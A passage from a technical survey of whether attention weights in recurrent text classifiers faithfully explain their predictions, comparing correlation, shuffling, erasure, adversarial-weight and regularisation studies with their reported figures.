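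For the first test, they scored every word in two other ways. The gradient score is the size of the derivative of the output with respect to the word's entry in the input, with the attention weights held fixed. This equals gradient × input without its sign. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when the word is missing, measured by the total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |\hat{y}_{1,k} - \hat{y}_{2,k}|$$

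With two classes, this is simply the change in the probability of either class.

They then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the measures agree on 70% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The table shows the average τ, with a range where it differed between the two classes. The last column is for an encoder that transforms each word's vector separately, so no information passes between words.

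| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, film-review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB, long film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

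Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth. They also acknowledge that τ has a weakness, which is that it counts every pair of words equally. Hospital notes in their data average 1,858 words, so most pairs compare two words that hardly matter. But this noise should also lower the agreement between gradient and leave-one-out scores, and those two agreed much better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. The noise should also affect the encoder that processes each word separately.

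The choice of measure makes a large difference. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) used Pearson's correlation, which depends mostly on the words with large scores. For an ordinary LSTM with attention, they found that the correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on the newsgroup posts. Their networks differed from those of Jain and Wallace, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that weights and gradients often agree on the few most important words and disagree about the order of the rest. People reading a heatmap mainly notice the darkest words, so Pearson's correlation is closer to how they use it. Even by this measure, agreement was poor on some tasks, at 0.43 for Amazon reviews and 0.19 for detecting questions with the same meaning.

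### Shuffled and adversarial weights

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the encoder's hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights randomly across positions and recomputed the output, 100 times for each text. For many texts, the median change in the output was small, even when one position had originally received a large weight.

They also searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. The measure of difference was the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

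$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha, \beta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \beta_t \ln\frac{\beta_t}{m_t} \qquad m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha_t + \beta_t)$$

which ranges from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights that share no position. The search maximised this divergence while allowing the class probabilities to move by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the network had put its largest weight on "waste" and given the review a score of 0.01. The search moved the weight to "was", and the score was still 0.01. For a large number of texts across the datasets, it found weights close to the maximum divergence.

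Different attention weights that give the same prediction are easy to find. Suppose three positions would give scores of 2, 1 and 0 on their own. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a total score of 1, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0, although the two sets put weight on entirely different positions. A review of 179 words, the IMDB average, has 179 weights. To keep the score unchanged, they need to satisfy only two equations, one for their sum and one for the score, so they can vary in 177 independent ways.

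The diabetes task was an exception. When the network predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the output a great deal, and the search could not move them far. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in a hospital note almost settle the matter, so the prediction falls apart when the network no longer attends to them. Tutek and Šnajder later saw the same sensitivity in an extreme form. Every change they made to a trained network's weights on this dataset reduced its F1 to 0, which means that it no longer identified a single diabetic patient. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases that the network finds, and 1 is perfect.)

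### Erasing states until the prediction changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They checked only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, whatever those states contain. To erase a state, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to add up to 1, and recomputed the output. Without the rescaling, the context vector would shrink towards zero in a way that did not occur in training.

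Serrano and Smith began with networks that apply attention first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. The networks sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. For each text, Serrano and Smith tried erasing the sentence with the largest weight and, separately, a random one. In 8–12% of texts, depending on the dataset, only erasing the sentence with the largest weight changed the predicted class. In 84–90%, neither erasure changed it, partly because texts repeat information. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

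They therefore also erased states one after another, in ranked order, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. Ranking by attention weight usually needed fewer than a random order, but often more than ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. In 10 of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts.

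The formula for the output explains this advantage. With two classes and a linear output layer, each position adds $\alpha_t\,(w \cdot h_t)$ to the score, so the gradient with respect to its attention weight is $w \cdot h_t$. A heatmap of raw weights omits this factor, so it doesn't fully describe even the last layer. Serrano and Smith also ranked states by the product of weight and gradient, which often needed slightly fewer erasures than the gradient alone.

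### Weights that a whole network has to learn

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlation results convincing but rejected the conclusion Jain and Wallace drew from changing the attention weights. In a trained network, a component trained together with the encoder and the output layer produces these weights. Jain and Wallace disconnected that component and chose new weights for each text separately. They did not show that any single network would produce such weights across a whole dataset.

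The original weights are also not false just because another set gives the same result. The fact that £5 and £5 add up to £10 is no reason to doubt a bill that lists £7 and £3. In the review above, the network did put its largest weight on "waste". The experiment shows that the prediction did not require these weights, but the explanation is about the weights the network used.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a fair test needs a task for which attention is useful. They trained networks whose weights were fixed to be equal at all positions and compared them with ordinary ones. Then they trained a whole network as an adversary. For each text, its loss was

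$$L = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the ordinary network, $a$ is the adversary and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The loss rewards the adversary for making the same predictions with different weights, and λ sets how much the difference counts. The table gives F1 and, for the adversary, the average divergence of its weights from the ordinary network's.

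| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights | Adversary | Adversary's divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – |

Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded the two news tasks because learned attention made almost no difference on them, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." One of these tasks used the newsgroup posts, which had given Jain and Wallace some of their lowest correlations. The exclusion is reasonable if the question is whether attention can ever explain a prediction. But a user of the newsgroup classifier sees the same kind of heatmap as users of other classifiers, with nothing to indicate that the weights are unnecessary.

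The adversaries support the critics more than the paper's title suggests. Each matched the ordinary network's F1 to within 0.01, even though its attention weights were clearly different. With a larger λ, the IMDB adversary reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, and its F1 was still 0.905. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that searching separately for each text had exaggerated how easily the weights can be changed. They also retrained the ordinary network from eight random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between these networks, which makes the large divergences in the original search less remarkable, but the weights on SST were surprisingly stable.

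Tutek and Šnajder repeated the adversarial training but were reluctant to conclude much from it. An adversary trained to copy the ordinary network's mistakes will tend to learn the same patterns in the data, which restricts the weights it can learn. A large divergence is also ambiguous, because the new weights may fall on irrelevant words or on other sensible ones. They also cite Danish Pruthi and colleagues, who showed that a network can learn to keep its attention away from chosen words without losing accuracy. A biased classifier could therefore appear to ignore the words that reveal its bias.

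### Borrowed weights as a guide to the words

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights identify useful words. They took the weights from a trained LSTM and fixed them in a simple network that processes each word separately and so cannot learn from context. The table shows the simple network's F1 with weights from different sources. The adversaries in the table were trained with the larger λ.

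| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights worked better than those the simple network learned itself, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights worked poorly except on the anaemia task, where most test cases belong to one class.

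However, the LSTM had processed the whole text before it assigned the weights, so the weights may also encode its prediction. Suppose it classifies a mixed review as positive and then gives most of the weight to the positive words. The simple network would classify the review correctly with these weights, even if the LSTM had reached its prediction in some other way. The test therefore shows that the weights fall on words that fit the prediction, but it doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words.

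By contrast, the IMDB adversary classified reviews with an F1 of 0.905, but the simple network reached only 0.700 with the adversary's weights. The words with the largest weights must therefore provide little information about the correct class on their own, while the hidden states at those positions contain enough to predict it. The recurrent encoder must have carried that information there from other words.

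By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Jain and Wallace accept that the attention component might almost never produce their adversarial weights, and that a prediction may have several valid explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that different weights can support the same predictions in some tasks, and that this should worry anyone who expects a heatmap to give the one faithful explanation. They do not object to using attention for plausible explanations.

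### Why recurrent encoders fare worse

Serrano and Smith tested whether the encoder affects how well attention weights identify the states a prediction depends on. They compared networks with bidirectional GRUs, networks in which each word's state could include only the two words on either side, and networks with no encoder. When attention covered all the words of a text, the recurrent networks often kept their prediction until a large share of the states had been removed. Networks with limited context changed their prediction much sooner, and those without an encoder sooner still. Without an encoder, ranking states by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better, but accuracy was 3 to 6 percentage points lower than with the recurrent encoder.

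A recurrent encoder spreads information over many positions, which also makes the states resemble one another. Suppose each state consists of a part $m$ that all positions share and a part $d_t$ of its own. Since the weights add up to 1, the context vector is

$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(m + d_t) = m + \sum_t \alpha_t\,d_t$$

The weights affect only the second term. If $m$ is enough to decide the prediction, shuffling the weights will not change it.

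Mohankumar and colleagues measured this resemblance by conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states in a text. It is 1 when all states point in the same direction. In ordinary LSTMs, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across tasks, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for randomly directed vectors. They describe the states as lying in a narrow cone, but the conicity on IMDB, 0.69, corresponds to an angle of about 46°. Conicity also counts all directions equally, while the prediction depends only on how similar the states are along the output weights.

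Tutek and Šnajder measured that agreement directly. They passed each hidden state alone through the output layer, as if it had all the attention, and recorded the resulting probability. If a few words decide the prediction, most positions should give a value near 0.5. The average was 0.625 on IMDB and 0.712 on SST, but 0.811 on the newsgroup posts and 0.887 on AG News. In the AG News classifier, the hidden state at an average position is almost enough to make the prediction by itself. This explains why equal weights work so well there, and why a heatmap for such a text shows little more than a choice among nearly equivalent positions.

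It may also explain why attention often falls on punctuation. Mohankumar and colleagues found that punctuation marks made up 11.0% of the tokens in Yelp reviews but received 28.6% of the attention. In Amazon reviews, they made up 10.5% of the tokens and received 34.0%. A full stop contains no information about a restaurant, but the LSTM's state at that point may summarise the sentence before it. The weight would then accurately show where the network got its information, even though the heatmap would make no sense to a reader.

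### Making the hidden states differ

If similar states make the weights meaningless, training the states to differ should help. Mohankumar and colleagues tried this in two ways. One version of the LSTM removes from each new state the part that points in the same direction as the sum of the earlier states:

$$h_t = \hat{h}_t - \frac{\hat{h}_t \cdot \bar{h}_t}{\bar{h}_t \cdot \bar{h}_t}\,\bar{h}_t \qquad \bar{h}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} h_i$$

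Here $\hat{h}_t$ is the state an ordinary LSTM would produce. The second version does not change the update rule but adds conicity to the training loss. The table compares it with the ordinary LSTM. "No context" is the accuracy of a network that processes each word separately, and the last column gives Pearson's correlation between attention weights and gradients.

| Task | Conicity | Accuracy, % | No context, % | Correlation with gradients |
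|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 → 0.20 | 81.8 → 80.0 | 80.1 | 0.71 → 0.83 |
| IMDB | 0.69 → 0.08 | 89.5 → 88.5 | 88.3 | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| Yelp | 0.53 → 0.06 | 95.6 → 95.4 | 92.9 | 0.55 → 0.79 |
| Amazon | 0.50 → 0.05 | 93.7 → 92.9 | 87.9 | 0.43 → 0.77 |
| Questions with the same meaning | 0.59 → 0.04 | 78.7 → 78.4 | 77.8 | 0.19 → 0.58 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.56 → 0.12 | 78.2 → 77.0 | 75.4 | 0.58 → 0.51 |
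| Questions on CNN articles | 0.45 → 0.06 | 63.1 → 58.2 | 37.4 | 0.58 → 0.75 |

The changed networks also depended more on their attention weights. Shuffling the weights altered the output more, and in most tasks erasing the top-ranked states changed the predicted class sooner. The share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1% on Yelp and from 34.0% to 13.8% on Amazon.

On SST and IMDB, the ordinary LSTM was slightly more accurate than the network without context, and the changed LSTM lost nearly all of that advantage. The changed LSTM may have become easier to explain on these datasets partly because it had stopped using context. Yelp, Amazon and the CNN questions are better evidence for the method because the changed LSTM kept much of the advantage there. In the inference task, agreement with gradients declined, so diverse states do not help on every task.

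### Keeping each state close to its word

Tutek and Šnajder traced the problem to the training objective. A text classifier gains nothing from remembering individual words once it has the information it needs for the label, so its state at a word need not say much about that word. They tried several ways to keep more of the word in the state. One of them, which they call tying, adds a penalty on the distance between the state and the word's input vector $e_t$:

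$$L_{tying} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

$\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another method hides some words during training and has the network predict them as a second task. The table shows F1 in per cent with the trained weights, followed by how many points it drops when the weights are shuffled.

| Task | Ordinary BiLSTM | With tying | With hidden words |
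|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2, loses 5.0 | 83.5, loses 18.0 | 82.8, loses 15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9, loses 3.9 | 95.0, loses 14.6 | 95.2, loses 6.6 |
| IMDB | 88.3, loses 13.4 | 87.1, loses 43.3 | 87.5, loses 26.5 |
| Newsgroup posts | 90.9, loses 14.1 | 91.4, loses 43.2 | 91.5, loses 66.0 |
| Anaemia | 92.4, loses 22.4 | 91.3, loses 27.6 | 89.7, loses 37.7 |

Tying also made individual states less decisive. The average probability from one state alone fell from 0.887 to 0.615 on AG News and from 0.712 to 0.586 on SST. An estimate of the information shared between a word and its state roughly doubled on both datasets.

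These results show that the predictions now depend on the weights, which a faithful heatmap requires, but not that the weights fall on the right words. The size of the losses is also hard to interpret. In one variant of the anaemia network, replacing the trained weights with equal ones reduced F1 from 91.0 to 0, so the network no longer found any positive cases. This can happen if neutral words dominate the average and push every text slightly to the same side of the decision threshold.

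A further problem is that shuffling the weights had less effect in a deeper network. It lowered the ordinary IMDB network's performance by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, but by only 1.4 points with three. With tying, the drop shrank from 43.3 to 21.3 points. Tutek and Šnajder call these experiments preliminary, and they do not consider their methods sufficient to guarantee a reliable explanation.

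### Whether a weight shows the direction of an effect

A position with a large weight can also lower the score, but a heatmap of raw weights does not show this. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often such heatmaps mislead. They removed the input with the largest weight and checked the network's confidence in its original prediction. If the confidence rose, the input had been lowering it, even though the heatmap had highlighted that input as if it were a reason for the prediction. They averaged the results over three ways of removing inputs, because each can disturb the network.

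In text classifiers with LSTM or convolutional encoders, the input with the largest attention weight had the wrong direction in 31% of Yelp reviews and 28% of AG News articles. When Liu and colleagues multiplied each weight by its gradient, these figures fell to 2% and 3%. Multiplying by only the sign of the gradient gave 16% and 18%, so the size of the gradient also matters. The product of weight and gradient also worked well in Serrano and Smith's erasures. It requires no change to the network and little extra computation, so there is no good reason to display the raw weights instead.

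However, the product does not undo the mixing in the encoder. In the "great food here" example, "here" would still get the largest contribution. Liu and colleagues also found that violations became more common as they added layers to the networks.

### Large weights and informative states

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, reached a more favourable conclusion by testing the states directly. They ranked the positions in each test text by attention weight, then grouped states of the same rank across all the texts. For each group, they estimated the mutual information between the states and the network's output, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other. If attention works as expected, groups with larger weights should share more information with the output.

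For a BiLSTM with additive attention, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.92, measured with a version of Kendall's τ that gives more importance to large weights. Across all encoders, the correlation averaged 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for dot-product attention, which scores each state without the tanh layer. Networks with low correlations tended to have nearly equal attention weights. Replacing the softmax with a function that produces more uneven weights raised the correlation or left it unchanged in 85 of 99 networks.

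The high correlation is compatible with the low ones Jain and Wallace reported, because they measured the correlation between weights and words rather than between weights and hidden states. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not connect the output to the input words. They also compare averages over a test set, so even with a correlation of 0.92, the darkest position in a given heatmap may not be the most informative.

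They repeated the analysis with adversaries trained as Wiegreffe and Pinter had proposed. The correlation fell by no more than 0.09 on any task, although the AG News adversary's weights diverged from the original weights by 0.664. An adversary's weights therefore still identify states that are informative in that network. If two networks make the same predictions but have different heatmaps, both heatmaps may be accurate, because the networks may have stored the decisive information in different places.

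### Human judgements

Asking people which heatmap looks more sensible tests an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness. Mohankumar and colleagues showed 15 computer science graduates pairs of heatmaps, one from an ordinary LSTM and one from the version trained to have diverse states. The graduates preferred the heatmap from the diverse version in 72.3% of Yelp reviews, 62.2% of inference problems and 88.4% of question pairs. This preference is consistent with the drop in attention on punctuation. The evidence on faithfulness comes from the erasure and shuffling tests, in which the same networks also did better.

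Training attention weights on human judgements can also make them plausible. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, studied networks that determine how one person or thing in a sentence regards or affects another. In "I respect my collaborator", for example, annotators had marked "respect" as the reason for the label. Adding a term to the training loss that pulled the attention weights towards the marked words improved the networks' scores by 4 to 8 points.

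Weights trained in this way will tend to look right whether or not the network relies on the marked words, so Zhong and colleagues also tested faithfulness. They masked one word at a time to find the one that most affected the network's confidence, then recorded that word's rank by attention weight, so a word with the fourth-largest weight scored four. They report that ordinary attention was not faithful by such tests, and that training on short, precise annotations corrected this in some cases. However, their written formula uses the word that annotators marked instead of the most influential one, so it would measure plausibility again if applied literally.

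*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) examines what makes attention plausible when two LSTMs read a pair of sentences and the network decides whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Users often want to know why such a system linked two sentences, but the data rarely include a correct explanation for it to learn from. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) compares the attention weights over a BiLSTM with words that people have marked and adjusts the training to bring the two closer. It uses recurrent encoders partly because preliminary tests on transformers similar to BERT gave little hope of finding a single layer or attention head with plausible weights.

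### What a reader may infer from a heatmap

*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022), a survey since extended to include papers from 2025, still calls it a matter of debate whether attention explains a model's predictions. For a given heatmap, the answer depends on what the encoder did before attention and on what the reader wants to know.

If the encoder transforms each word separately, or if the network is built like RETAIN, each position represents only its own input. That position's term in the score then depends only on that input, as long as the attention weights stay fixed.

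With a recurrent encoder, the darkest position in an attention heatmap marks the hidden state the network weighted most. Readers can reasonably treat that state as informative if the weights are clearly uneven, the attention is additive, and a network trained with equal weights does noticeably worse on the task. When the weights are nearly equal, their order means little. Another check is to pass each hidden state through the output layer separately. If most states give the same answer, as in the AG News classifier, the network could have attended almost anywhere and made the same prediction.

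A large attention weight on a word does not show that the word caused the prediction. In the hate-speech detector, a transformer mixes information between words before the BiLSTM mixes it again, so the state at a highly weighted word may mostly reflect the rest of the sentence. In the machine monitor, a large weight on the twenty-eighth cycle may come from damage that first appeared in the tenth. An engineer can test this by replacing the readings from the tenth cycle with normal ones, running the network again and seeing whether the predicted lifetime changes.
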